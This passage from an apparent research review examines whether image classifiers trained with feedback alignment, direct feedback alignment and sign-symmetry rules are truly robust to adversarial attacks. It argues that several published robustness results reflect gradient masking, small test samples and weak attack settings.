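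The law restricts how a unit's weight divides between its two sides, but it does not limit the product of the two sides, which determines how strongly the output reacts to the input. In the linear case, the law reduces to the constant of Girotti and colleagues, where the restriction had no effect on the function. In a nonlinear network, it could steer training towards a different function, but no one has shown that such a function would have a larger adversarial distance.

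*Align, then memorise* (Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2020) studies DFA in two-layer networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network from unlimited data. The output weights first align with the feedback weights, then give up some of that alignment to fit the teacher. Among the solutions that fit equally well, training ends at the one that agrees best with the feedback weights. When the hidden units are sigmoidal, these solutions differ only in the signs of some units' weights, and flipping the signs of both a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged. All of these solutions compute the same function, so the choice among them cannot affect robustness.

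In deeper networks, the choice of training rule may matter. Refinetti and colleagues trained four-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from different starting weights but with the same feedback matrices. The final weights of different direct feedback alignment runs had a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 1, compared with at most 0.01 for backpropagation. The feedback matrices therefore steer training towards the same region of weight space. The experiment did not measure how sensitive networks in that region are to small input changes. The result also suggests a possible weakness, because an attacker who knew the feedback matrices could train a substitute close to the target and use it to develop attacks.

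Very wide networks are the one setting where theory implies that FA and BP learn different functions. In these networks each weight moves only slightly, and what the network learns depends on the neural tangent kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs that is the sum of one part from each layer. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* shows that under FA the first layer's part starts close to zero, because the random feedback weights are independent of the output weights. The proof that training succeeds relies on that part staying small. The network then learns almost as if its first layer were frozen at random values, while under BP both layers contribute.

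That is a real difference, but the analysis covers training error and alignment and gives no bound on the adversarial distance. The proof also requires an impractically large width, which grows with the fourth power of the number of training examples. For the 60,000 images of MNIST, that is about $10^{19}$ before any constants. According to the same work, the FA update is not the gradient of any modified loss, so theorists cannot identify the function FA tends to learn by finding a modified loss that it minimizes.

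Existing results on margins do not show that either BP or FA makes networks harder to attack. Theorists have shown that BP drives the weights of certain networks, including ReLU networks without biases, towards a solution of a margin-maximization problem. That margin is measured relative to the size of the weights, not to changes in the pixels, and BP networks are still easy to attack. There is no matching theorem for FA. Robertson and Koyejo prove that two-layer networks converge, assuming that a straight line, or its equivalent in many dimensions, can separate the training data with a large margin. They do not prove that the trained network has a large margin.

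Robertson and Koyejo also tested overfitting by training two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST digits, a fifth of which had wrong labels. With FA, sign-symmetry and ordinary gradient descent, the networks fitted the wrong labels but still classified new digits well. Such networks can still have a small adversarial distance, because a network that has memorized a mislabelled digit gives the wrong answer at that image, and an attacker only needs one such point close to a correctly classified image. Robertson and Koyejo suggest that the feedback weights might act as a prior that improves generalization, and they leave robustness to shifts in the data for future work. Predictive coding, unlike FA, has a theory that includes explicit robustness bounds.

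## White-box attacks that use the training rule's own feedback weights

Experiments on the robustness of feedback alignment are older than most of this theory. Akrout presented the first at a NeurIPS workshop in 2019, and to his knowledge nobody had previously attacked a network trained without weight transport. Later studies tested more rules, deeper networks and more attacks, and usually attributed the apparent robustness to the poor quality of the rules' gradients. This explanation works only if the attacks used those gradients, so interpreting each experiment requires knowing where the attack got its gradient.

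### Feedback alignment on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Akrout trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, once with BP and once with FA, and attacked both versions with three gradient methods. Two of them were FGSM and BIM. The third, the momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM), accumulates gradients from step to step:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\rVert}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1}).$$

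With $\mu = 0.8$, each step keeps 80% of the accumulated direction, so a single misleading gradient cannot easily reverse the attack's direction. BIM and MI-FGSM ran for ten steps, and $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1.

On MNIST, the BP network's accuracy fell to 0.03%, while the FA network's stayed at about 97% (98% according to the abstract) under all three attacks and at every $\varepsilon$. Akrout concluded that networks trained with FA can be harder to fool, "providing actual robustness".

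Akrout's conclusions also indicate that the perturbations for the FA network came from its feedback weights, since he wrote of the MNIST result that "FA networks are robust to adversarial examples generated with FA". He therefore attacked the BP network with its exact input gradient but the FA network with a gradient computed through the feedback weights. To support a claim of actual robustness, the FA network would also have had to withstand an attack that used its exact input gradient. The closest Akrout came to this was a transfer test, in which adversarial examples generated on the BP network fooled the FA network.

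On CIFAR-10, the FA network's accuracy also fell, though more slowly than the BP network's, and Akrout described the gap as significant mainly for $\varepsilon$ below ½. A misdirected gradient could also produce this pattern, because colour photographs are harder to classify than digits and a network that can barely tell them apart will probably fail under less noise. Akrout did not extend his MNIST conclusions to CIFAR-10, and asked for more exhaustive tests on complex datasets.

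Two years later Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout ran such a test on CIFAR-10 with all five rules that BioTorch supports. They attacked their ResNet-20 networks on all 10,000 test images with the open-source package Torchattacks, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01. The four white-box attacks were FGSM, PGD, averaged PGD and a PGD variant from the TRADES training method. This variant replaces the cross-entropy loss with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved. Over this range of $\varepsilon$, accuracy fell significantly for the BP and sign-symmetry networks but not for the FA and DFA networks.

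Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout do not state outright which gradient their attacks used, but they attribute the better results of frSF and brSF over uSF to noisier gradients. The exact input gradient contains no such noise, so the attacks on FA and sign-symmetry networks almost certainly used the replacement backward functions.

The case is less clear for DFA because training doesn't constrain what the backward function passes to the pixels. It could pass a random projection of the output error, which would add noise to the image, or zeros, which would leave the image unchanged. Either would give a flat curve.

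### Sign-symmetry and fine-tuning

Sign-symmetry networks fell between BP and FA in this study. Berriche and colleagues propose a method that uses this intermediate position. They train a network with BP first and then fine-tune it with sign-symmetry, to keep the accuracy of BP and gain the robustness of sign-symmetry.

They started from three standard image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, that others had trained on ImageNet with BP. They replaced the last layer of each and fine-tuned all the weights with either BP or one of the three sign-symmetry rules. Fine-tuning lasted 10 or 20 epochs, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for the old layers and $10^{-4}$ for the new one. The target tasks were CIFAR-10, ImageNet and two collections of everyday photographs, MS COCO and NUS-WIDE. Because every version of a classifier began from the same weights, their clean accuracies ended up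 close, so this comparison is better controlled than one between BP and FA networks trained from scratch.

The attacks were FGSM and PGD with only five steps of size $\varepsilon/3$, with $\varepsilon$ ranging from 0.001 to 0.5. The BP-tuned ResNet-18's accuracy fell to zero by $\varepsilon = 0.1$, while the sign-symmetry versions' accuracy declined gradually. The largest gap was 71.88 percentage points. Of the three rules, frSF was the most consistent.

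The figure of 71.88 equals 23/32, and every classification accuracy that Berriche and colleagues tabulate, for clean images and for gradient-free attacks, is also a multiple of 1/32, up to rounding. They write that they attacked 5,000 images per dataset, but accuracies measured on 5,000 images would move in steps of 0.02 points, not 3.125. The accuracies seem to come from a single batch of 32 images, which was also the batch size in training. If so, the largest gap amounts to 23 images, which is too many to be chance, but the smaller differences carry little information. An accuracy of 90.62% is 29 correct images out of 32, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 97%. Their finding that sign-symmetry matched or beat BP in clean accuracy often depends on a difference of one or two images.

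They also tested image retrieval, where the scores do not have this pattern. A search returns the stored pictures whose 32-bit codes differ from the query's in the fewest bits. The measure is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the top of the list contains pictures of the same class as the query. Two five-step attacks change the query image to move its code away from the correct one. The Hamming attack gradient (HAG) is designed to flip as many bits as possible, while the smart discrete hashing attack (SDHA) concentrates on the bits that matter most to the ranking. Without an attack, uSF and frSF did better than BP in 6 of 12 combinations of network and dataset. Under attack at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the mAP of the BP-tuned VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet classes dropped to about 12%, compared with roughly 40% for the sign-symmetry versions.

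Berriche and colleagues attribute the robustness to approximate gradients, whose use "obfuscates the use of exact gradients" by the attacker. This describes gradient masking. They concede that white-box attacks usually target BP-trained networks and that attacks designed for biologically plausible rules would be fairer. They leave designing such an attack to future work, although copying the forward weights into ordinary layers would be enough to build one.

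### Rule-by-rule results on a deeper network

Hamzaoui and Baghdadi (2025) report more detailed numbers in *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules*. Architecture search automatically tries many network designs and keeps the best. Their search chose a learning rule for each layer along with the layer's operation, so one network could mix FA with sign-symmetry. They compared the resulting network on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-56 networks that each used a single rule throughout. They took code for the alignment layers from BioTorch, so their attack software presumably used the same replacement backward functions.

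| Attack | $\varepsilon$ | Steps | FA | uSF | frSF | brSF | BP | Mixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 0 | – | 65.8% | 91.6% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 92.0% | 95.2% |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 1 | 61.7% | 14.6% | 18.8% | 73.4% | 12.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD | 0.35 | 10 | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.6% |
| TPGD | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 7 | 67.2% | 40.6% | 46.1% | 50.0% | 33.6% | 67.5% |
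| Auto-PGD | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 50 | 33.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.0% |

Hamzaoui and Baghdadi describe TPGD as targeted PGD, while Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout use the same abbreviation for the TRADES variant.

The FA results contradict each other if one takes them as measurements of robustness. Every perturbation that Auto-PGD may use at 8/255 is also available to PGD at 0.35, a limit eleven times as large. The true robust accuracy at 0.35 therefore cannot exceed 33.6%, the accuracy under Auto-PGD, yet the accuracy under PGD was 63.3%. The FA network scored 1.4 points higher under TPGD than on clean images. A gradient-free search that could alter only one pixel lowered the same network's accuracy by 18 points, over four times the drop from an FGSM step that could shift every pixel by 0.35.

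The attack settings partly explain this result. PGD started from a random point within the limit and took ten steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 0.078. Most of the permitted 0.35 could therefore come only from random noise. An FA network that loses 2.5 points under this attack tolerates noise well, but that does not make it adversarially robust.

Auto-PGD can make progress with a poor gradient because it tracks the loss, which it computes in the ordinary forward pass. It saves the image with the highest loss so far and returns to it when it reduces its step size. Even nearly random steps then amount to a crude search, which has some chance of succeeding in fifty steps. This could explain the 30-point difference between the two attacks, although Hamzaoui and Baghdadi do not examine it.

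The table is much less favourable to sign-symmetry than the results of Berriche and colleagues. The uSF network had almost the same clean accuracy as the BP network, 91.6% against 92.0%, and both fell to zero under PGD and Auto-PGD. Under FGSM, uSF had a 2.1-point advantage. A partly correct gradient is enough when the attacker takes many steps, since each step still tends to raise the loss, and five-step PGD gives the attacker fewer chances to do this. The two studies also used different networks and training, so the number of steps may not fully explain the discrepancy.

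The brSF network's 73.4% accuracy under FGSM does not fit the other results. The frSF network, with the same clean accuracy, kept only 18.8%. The two rules differ only in whether training redraws the random magnitudes after each update. Their feedback matrices should match the forward weights about equally well at the time of the attack, so the rules don't obviously explain the 55-point gap. The gap may come from the particular training run, which could be tested by repeating the training with different random seeds.

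The mixed-rule network's robustness is the hardest to attribute to low accuracy, since it had the highest clean accuracy in the table and still kept over 60% under every gradient attack. Hamzaoui and Baghdadi argue that using different rules in different layers presents an adversary with a moving target, but the forward computation does not change after training.

A simpler explanation is that a single FA layer near the input is enough to scramble the attack direction. If the search placed some FA layers there and used sign-symmetry in most of the others, the network would combine high clean accuracy with a useless attack direction. The mixed network's results fit this explanation because they hardly depend on attack strength. Its robust accuracy stayed between 60.6% and 67.5% as the perturbation limit ranged from 8/255 to 0.35 and the number of steps from 1 to 50.

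Hamzaoui and Baghdadi also compare their 61.1% under FGSM and 60.6% under PGD with the 53.2% and 48.2% of RobustNAS, a search method for robust architectures. The RobustNAS figures are for $\varepsilon = 8/255$, and Hamzaoui and Baghdadi argue that their own network faced a stronger attack because their limit was larger. But a larger limit makes an attack stronger only if the attack changes the input in a direction that increases the loss.

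### Limits large enough to erase the image

With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the grey-image check at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives an upper bound on the accuracy that could remain after a full-strength attack in each study.

| Study | Largest $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy or mAP reported at a large $\varepsilon$ | Most that a full-strength attack could leave at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrout, FA on MNIST | 1 | about 97% | about 10% |
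| Berriche and colleagues, retrieval on 100 ImageNet classes | 0.5 | about 40% (sign-symmetry), 12% (BP) | about 1% |
| Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | no large $\varepsilon$ tested | 10% |
| Hamzaoui and Baghdadi, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 60.6% (mixed rules), 63.3% (FA) | 10% |

Akrout's MNIST curve fails the check by a wide margin. His formula for MI-FGSM makes this worse, because as printed it takes ten steps of size $\varepsilon$ with no projection, so a pixel could change by up to ten times the full range from black to white. A network that still classifies 97% of the digits correctly after that must have received images that had barely changed.

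The flat curves for FGSM and BIM could come from a zero gradient at the pixels, which FA code can easily produce because training never needs an error signal below the first layer. They could also come from a different pixel scale, since Akrout does not specify his. Programmers often normalize MNIST images by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.31. On that scale, $\varepsilon = 1$ is only 31% of the range from black to white, and turning all images grey would take an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.6. A LeNet might well tolerate random noise of that size, which would explain the flat curves without a zero gradient, but the ten full steps of MI-FGSM would still be too much for it. Under either explanation, the flat curves would not be evidence that the FA network resists adversarial examples.

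In the retrieval experiments, the attack failed on the BP networks as well. If every query becomes the same grey picture, every query returns the same list, and the mAP on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, should be around 10%. Berriche and colleagues report that the mAP of the BP-tuned VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 fell by 28.65% from 85.2% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. That leaves it above 56%, whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the start. Feedback weights cannot be the reason, because the BP network supplied exact gradients apart from the surrogate for the final binary step. The attack was too weak, and Berriche and colleagues say they chose its settings for speed over strength. The 12% and 40% figures on ImageNet both come from attacks that fell far short of what the limit allows.

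The pixel scale matters here too. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet take images whose pixel values have been divided by a standard deviation of about 0.23. If the limit of 0.5 applied to those scaled values, it would be only about 11% of the brightness range and the check would be uninformative. Berriche and colleagues do not say which scale they used.

The other two studies stayed below 0.5, so this test cannot be applied to them. Hamzaoui and Baghdadi's limit of 0.35 comes close, however. It lets an attacker set every pixel between 0.15 and 0.85 to the same grey and move the rest to values between 0.35 and 0.65. Very little of the picture remains, and it would be remarkable if a network that never saw adversarial examples in training could classify 60% of such images correctly.

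### Clean accuracy as a competing explanation

Besides the misdirected gradient, the flat curves of FA and DFA are also hard to trust because these networks have learned much less than the BP network they are compared with. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout measured the following test errors for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

| Rule | Match between feedback and forward weights | Test error | White-box curve up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
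|---|---|---|---|
| BP | exact | 8.63% | falls |
| uSF | signs | 10.05% | falls |
| brSF | signs, random magnitudes | 11.02% | falls less than uSF |
| frSF | signs, random magnitudes | 11.20% | falls less than uSF |
| FA | only what training brings about | 32.16% | almost flat |
| DFA | only what training brings about | 45.94% | almost flat |

The rules rank in the same order by weight asymmetry, by clean error and, as far as they can be separated on it, by apparent robustness. This experiment alone cannot show whether asymmetry or clean error is responsible for the apparent robustness. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout noticed the pattern and described accuracy and robustness as complementary, in line with the trade-off between the two on which the TRADES method is based. However, that trade-off concerns robustness to the worst perturbation within the limit, not accuracy under an attack that never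 finds that perturbation.

Low clean accuracy can distort the comparison. With 45.94% error, the DFA network classifies about 5,400 of the 10,000 test images correctly, while the BP network classifies about 9,100 correctly. The images that only the BP network gets right are probably difficult ones that lie closer to the boundary between classes and are easier to attack. They affect the BP network's robust accuracy but not the DFA network's. A network that starts with lower accuracy also has less accuracy to lose. Akrout's CIFAR-10 result, in which the FA network declined at a lower rate, is open to this objection. His paper does not give the clean accuracies in numbers, but a five-layer LeNet that Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD had an error of 46.69% with FA and 14.23% with BP.

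Finally, a network that has learned little may respond less to its input altogether, which would make its curve flatter still.

Some of the results break the link between clean error and apparent robustness, and they all point to the gradient as the main cause:

- On MNIST the two explanations come apart because every rule does well. LeNet networks trained by Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout had 0.91% error with BP, 1.7% with FA and 1.61% with DFA. A difference of less than one point cannot account for the gap of 97 points that Akrout measured with a similar network.
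- The mixed-rule network of Hamzaoui and Baghdadi had a lower clean error than the BP network, and its curves were still nearly flat.
- The ResNet-56 networks trained with uSF and with BP had nearly equal clean accuracy, and PGD brought both to zero.

On CIFAR-10, poor accuracy may contribute to the apparent robustness of plain FA and DFA networks, but the four studies don't show how much. As a control, they could have used a BP network with the same clean error, obtained by stopping training early or using a smaller network, but none did. They could also have compared the networks only on images that both classify correctly before the attack.

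Switching from SGD to Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the error of the DFA ResNet-20 from 45.94% to 32.16%, the same error as the FA network under SGD. The DFA network's white-box curves were nearly flat with both optimizers, despite the 14-point difference in clean accuracy. Its error was still far above BP's 8.63%, and no optimizer closed the gap between the alignment methods and BP. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the gap was already about 4 points, with 13.06% error for FA and 9.20% for BP. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 had 85.25% error with FA and 82.45% with DFA, against 30.39% with BP. An attack on a network that classifies only 15% of images correctly would hardly be informative, and the robustness tests of plain FA and DFA in these studies go no further than CIFAR-10.

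### Attacks with exact gradients

Attacking an FA or DFA network with exact input gradients would settle the matter. No published study seems to have done this for networks trained with the plain rules, though it would take little new work because the trained networks and attack packages exist. With the same images and the same $\varepsilon$, the difference between the results of PGD through the feedback weights and PGD on a copy with ordinary layers would measure the masking. Any advantage over a BP network with equal clean error that remained under the second attack would come from the learned function.

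Folchini (2024), in *Direct Feedback Alignment for Continual Learning, Bayesian Neural Networks*, let the DFA feedback matrices change during training, so that the forward weights kept realigning and passed through a series of different solutions, which she combined into an ensemble. The ensembles were more accurate than a single network trained with BP and more resistant to gradient-based attacks. Folchini notes in her introduction that averaging over an ensemble is a known way to reduce the risk from adversarial examples, so the effect may owe more to the averaging than to DFA. Separating the two would require comparing against an ensemble of BP networks and attacking with exact gradients of the averaged output.

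Until someone runs the exact-gradient test, the most informative white-box figure for plain FA is the Auto-PGD result on ResNet-56. It shows that the network's robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ is at most 33.6%, about half its clean accuracy. The BP network scored 0.0% under the same attack, but the attack used the exact gradient only for the BP network.

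## Transfer and gradient-free attacks on the same networks

Transfer and gradient-free attacks do not run the target's backward pass, so its feedback weights cannot cause them to fail. All four studies that reported white-box robustness also ran at least one such attack on their networks. A successful attack of this kind shows that adversarial examples exist within the perturbation limit, even if white-box attacks found none. A failed one is weaker evidence, because the attacker may have known too little about the network or made too few queries.

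### Transfer between BP and FA networks

Akrout ran transfer attacks between his two LeNet networks, using each in turn as the surrogate (the network that supplies the gradient). He tested each set of altered images on both networks.

| Network that supplied the gradient | Network under attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | BP | fooled | fooled |
| BP | FA | fooled | fooled |
| FA | FA | not fooled | partly fooled |
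| FA | BP | not fooled | fooled more as ε grows |

The second row contradicts the claim of "actual robustness". The FA network's accuracy on MNIST stayed near 97% under attacks that used its own gradient, but fell over the same range of ε on adversarial images made with the BP network. The losses at ε of 0.5 and above are weak evidence, because on a 0-to-1 pixel scale an attacker can then erase the digit. Below 0.5, the transferred images are adversarial examples that attacks using the FA network's own gradient did not find.

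The last row points to the defective gradient. Akrout's abstract says that FA networks also "generate non-transferable adversarial examples". On MNIST, however, those images did not fool the FA network either, so they were not adversarial examples for any network in the experiment. Attacks using the BP network's own gradient fooled it easily. Since the FA perturbations harmed neither this fragile network nor the one that produced them, the fault is probably in the perturbations.

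CIFAR-10 fits this reading, since large random noise also breaks a CIFAR-10 network more readily than a digit classifier. A test with random signs at the same ε would have confirmed it, but Akrout did not report one. The CIFAR-10 result also rules out one explanation for the flat MNIST curve. If the code had returned a zero gradient at the pixels for structural reasons, it would have done so on both datasets. The attack would then have left the CIFAR-10 images unaltered, and they could not have fooled the BP network. Rounding could still have produced a zero gradient on MNIST, where the network is right about almost every digit and probably very confident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) documents this fault in networks that read voting ballots, where the networks often gave one class a confidence of exactly 1.

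One-way transfer can have another cause. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) found on MNIST that examples made on support vector machines (SVMs), a simpler kind of classifier, transferred less often to neural networks. An FA network might also learn a simpler function with weaknesses that a BP network does not share. But the SVM examples did fool other SVMs, whereas Akrout's FA images failed on the network they were made on.

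Adversarial examples transferred from the BP network to the FA network, which suggests that the two networks are sensitive to many of the same input changes. Cappelli and colleagues report an opposing transfer result for DFA networks with a hidden optical layer. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) found that the adversarial directions of two networks with independent random starting weights begin to align within the first few training steps, before accuracy has improved. Mądry and colleagues observed that transfer weakens when networks have more capacity or train against a stronger adversary.

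### One set of weights, two gradients

Akrout's comparison changes two things at once, the network that supplies the gradient and the way the attack computes it. Lin and Sengupta (2025) examined these changes separately in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*. They worked mainly with spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses, but repeated the tests on ordinary LeNet networks. They compared BP with FA, DFA and local error learning (LE), in which each layer learns from its own error, computed through a fixed random readout.

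They first replaced the transposed weights in the backward pass with random matrices, layer by layer. FGSM did less damage with each replacement, until the effect levelled off at four layers. They then built a "hybrid attack", which copies the target's weights into a network that uses ordinary backpropagation and takes the gradient for FGSM or PGD from the copy.

Exact-gradient attacks, which the four earlier studies left out, have therefore been tested on plain FA and DFA networks, but only small ones. Attacks on spiking networks still use approximate gradients, because a spike has no useful derivative and the attacker needs a smooth substitute, as in BPDA.

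The hybrid attack did more damage than attacks through the feedback weights, both for FGSM and three-step PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for FGSM on a set of hand gestures recorded by an event camera. Lin and Sengupta, who averaged each result over five runs, called the earlier resilience "largely an artifact of gradient obfuscation". Ordinary networks were more vulnerable to the hybrid FGSM than spiking ones. Lin and Sengupta attribute this to the discrete activity of spiking neurons, which is a property of the neuron rather than the learning rule.

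Differences in clean accuracy confound this comparison less than on deep networks. The ordinary LeNet reached 74.4% on CIFAR-10 with BP, 71.1% with FA, 68.3% with DFA and 64.6% with LE. On MNIST, all four scored between 98.2% and 99.3%. In the ResNet-20 experiments, FA trailed BP by more than 23 points.

The word "largely" leaves room for a small real advantage, and the attacks were too weak to exclude one. The PGD step size was 0.07, larger than the highest CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 16/255 (about 0.063). The first of the three steps therefore moved each pixel to the edge of its permitted range, and the other two could not make fine adjustments. A longer run with smaller steps would probably lower every network's accuracy further.

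Their transfer test adds a control that Akrout's lacked by keeping the surrogate the same and changing only the gradient. The attacker knows the target's architecture but not its weights, so he attacks a surrogate with the same architecture and learning rule. He can compute the gradient through the surrogate's feedback weights, or copy the surrogate's weights into ordinary layers and use backpropagation. Adversarial examples from the copied version transferred better on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained with random feedback can therefore supply effective adversarial examples if the attacker differentiates the forward pass.

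This also affects adversarial training, a defence that trains a network on attacked images. Lin and Sengupta warn that if the attacks use the feedback weights, the network learns to withstand only weak examples.

### The Square attack and the few-pixel attack

Gradient-free attacks do not need a surrogate network. The Square attack, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, searches randomly for perturbations within the same L-infinity limit as PGD and shifts the pixels in each square patch it tries up or down by the full ε.

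The few-pixel attack limits the number of pixels changed rather than the size of the change. It uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates, each a list of pixel positions and colours. The algorithm mixes candidates to form new ones and keeps those that lower the network's score for the correct class.

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout ran a few-pixel attack, changing one to five pixels, and the Square attack on their ResNet-20 networks. Because each image needs many queries, they used 500 test images instead of the full 10,000. FA and the sign-symmetry rules were more resistant than BP to the few-pixel attack, but none of the alternative rules improved on BP under Square. With 500 images, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ±4.4 points, so the test could have missed a small benefit but not a large one.

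The Square result is more relevant to the white-box curves because both use the same kind of perturbation. The FA and DFA networks barely lost accuracy under four gradient attacks but degraded under Square's random search, which is a symptom of gradient masking.

The two gradient-free attacks can disagree without either being wrong. In the linear approximation, with $g$ the exact input gradient, the most that each kind of perturbation can add to the loss is

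$$\text{L-infinity: } \varepsilon \sum_i \lvert g_i\rvert, \qquad \text{few-pixel: } \max_{\lvert S\rvert = n}\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i\,\lvert g_i\rvert,$$

where $S$ is a set of $n$ pixels and $c_i$ is the largest change that pixel $i$ allows. The L-infinity attack depends on the total of the gradient and the few-pixel attack on its largest entries. Suppose two networks have gradients that sum to 100 over 1,000 pixels. If one spreads this evenly, five pixels with $c_i = 1$ add 0.5 to the loss. If the other has a fifth of the total in five pixels, the same attack adds 20. The two networks are equally exposed to small changes everywhere, but not to large changes at a few points. The few-pixel benefit may thus be a real property of the learned function, but it is no evidence of robustness to FGSM or PGD.

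Hamzaoui and Baghdadi found a similar few-pixel benefit on ResNet-56. With five altered pixels, the BP network kept 28.2% accuracy, uSF 34.4%, frSF 35.4%, and brSF and FA 38.0% each. Their search tried only about 110 candidates per image, using a population of 10 and ten steps. A CIFAR image has 8,192 possible one-pixel changes even if one counts only the eight most extreme colours at each of its 1,024 positions. A larger search might narrow the gaps.

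Hamzaoui and Baghdadi's mixed-rule network kept 84.9% under the same attack, far more than any ResNet. This may be due to their use of cutout in training rather than to the learning rules. Cutout blanks a 16-by-16 square in each training image, which discourages reliance on any small group of pixels. The ResNets followed the training set-up of Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, which does not list cutout. The mixed-rule network's searched architecture also differs from a ResNet.

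### When less information does more damage

Hamzaoui and Baghdadi also ran Square and a transfer attack, both at ε = 8/255, the limit they used for Auto-PGD. The transfer attack was a single FGSM step on a surrogate from RobustBench, a public benchmark that includes networks built to withstand attacks.

| Attack at 8/255 | FA | uSF | frSF | brSF | BP | Mixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 91.6% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 92.0% | 95.2% |
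| Auto-PGD, 50 steps | 33.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.0% |
| Square | 34.6% | 53.4% | 55.3% | 46.6% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Transfer, one step | 25.0% | 51.0% | 46.3% | 44.4% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

The attacks on the BP network rank as expected. Fifty steps with the exact gradient reduce its accuracy to zero, while attacks without access to the weights leave about half. For the FA network, a single step computed on another network's weights did at least as much damage as fifty steps through its own backward pass. This transfer attack lowers the upper bound on the FA network's robust accuracy from 33.6% to 25.0%, well below the BP network's 44.7% under the same attack. The FA network also keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy, 38% against 49%.

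The mixed network also loses more accuracy to the transfer attack than to Auto-PGD, with 53.5% under transfer and 67.0% under Auto-PGD. Hamzaoui and Baghdadi stress that it beat every ResNet under Square, with 58.5% against 55.3% for the best of them. But it started from a higher clean accuracy, and both it and the best ResNet kept about 61.5% of their clean accuracy. Its 53.5% under transfer doesn't show that it is robust either, since a BP network with 44.7% accuracy under the same transfer attack falls to 0% under an exact-gradient attack.

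The printed percentages suggest that these figures come from small samples. Five of the six transfer accuracies are multiples of 1/480, and eleven of the twelve non-zero white-box accuracies for the single-rule ResNets are multiples of 1/128. If FA's 33.6% means 43 images out of 128, its margin of error is about eight points, so the gap between 33.6% and 25.0% could be chance. Chance could not explain the contrast with BP, where the exact-gradient attack beat the transfer attack by 44.7 points.

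The sign-symmetry networks follow the normal order, and none is clearly more robust than BP. Under the Square attack, uSF and frSF did slightly better than BP, and brSF did slightly worse. Under transfer attacks, their results ranged from 0.3 points below BP's to 6.3 points above.

### Boundary and HopSkipJump after sign-symmetry fine-tuning

Square needs the network's scores, but some attacks need only the final label. The Boundary Attack pairs each small random step with a small step towards the original image, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. HopSkipJump finds a point where the label is about to change and adds many small random perturbations there. It then reverses the perturbations that do not leave the label wrong and averages them with the rest to estimate the gradient.

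The estimate is only as good as the number of queries. If the boundary is locally flat, a short derivation gives the cosine between the estimate and the true direction as roughly

$$\rho \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi d / 2B}}$$

for $d$ input values and $B$ random perturbations. With 100 queries on a CIFAR image, where $d$ = 3,072, $\rho$ is about 0.14. On a 224-by-224 colour image it is 0.02, and even 10,000 queries raise it only to 0.20. A query attack on a small budget can therefore make any network look robust, including one trained with BP.

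Berriche and colleagues used both attacks to check their fine-tuned classifiers. They tried three architectures on three datasets, which gives 18 comparisons of four training rules. These rows show the range, in per cent as printed:

| Network and dataset | Attack | BP | uSF | frSF | brSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | None | 93.75 | 96.87 | 90.62 | 90.62 |
| | Boundary | 9.38 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
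| | HopSkipJump | 15.6 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 12.5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | None | 96.87 | 96.87 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| | Boundary | 12.5 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| | HopSkipJump | 3.12 | 6.2 | 3.15 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-18, MS COCO | None | 53.12 | 65.62 | 65.62 | 65.62 |
| | Boundary | 68.7 | 18.7 | 65.6 | 25.0 |
| | HopSkipJump | 59.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 62.5 |

Berriche and colleagues report "no explicit tendency for any of the methods". They had expected this, and they consider it a point in favour of sign-symmetry that the method did no worse than backpropagation.

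The individual entries are weak evidence because, like the clean accuracies, they probably come from one batch of 32 images per cell and not from the stated 5,000. This sample size is inferred from arithmetic, and the error estimates below depend on it. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p$ = 0.5 this is 8.8 points for 32 images and 0.7 points for 5,000. With 32 images, two networks with accuracies near 50% would have to differ by about 25 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. In the CIFAR-10 row for the Boundary Attack, 9.38% and 18.75% would be three and six correctly classified images out of 32.

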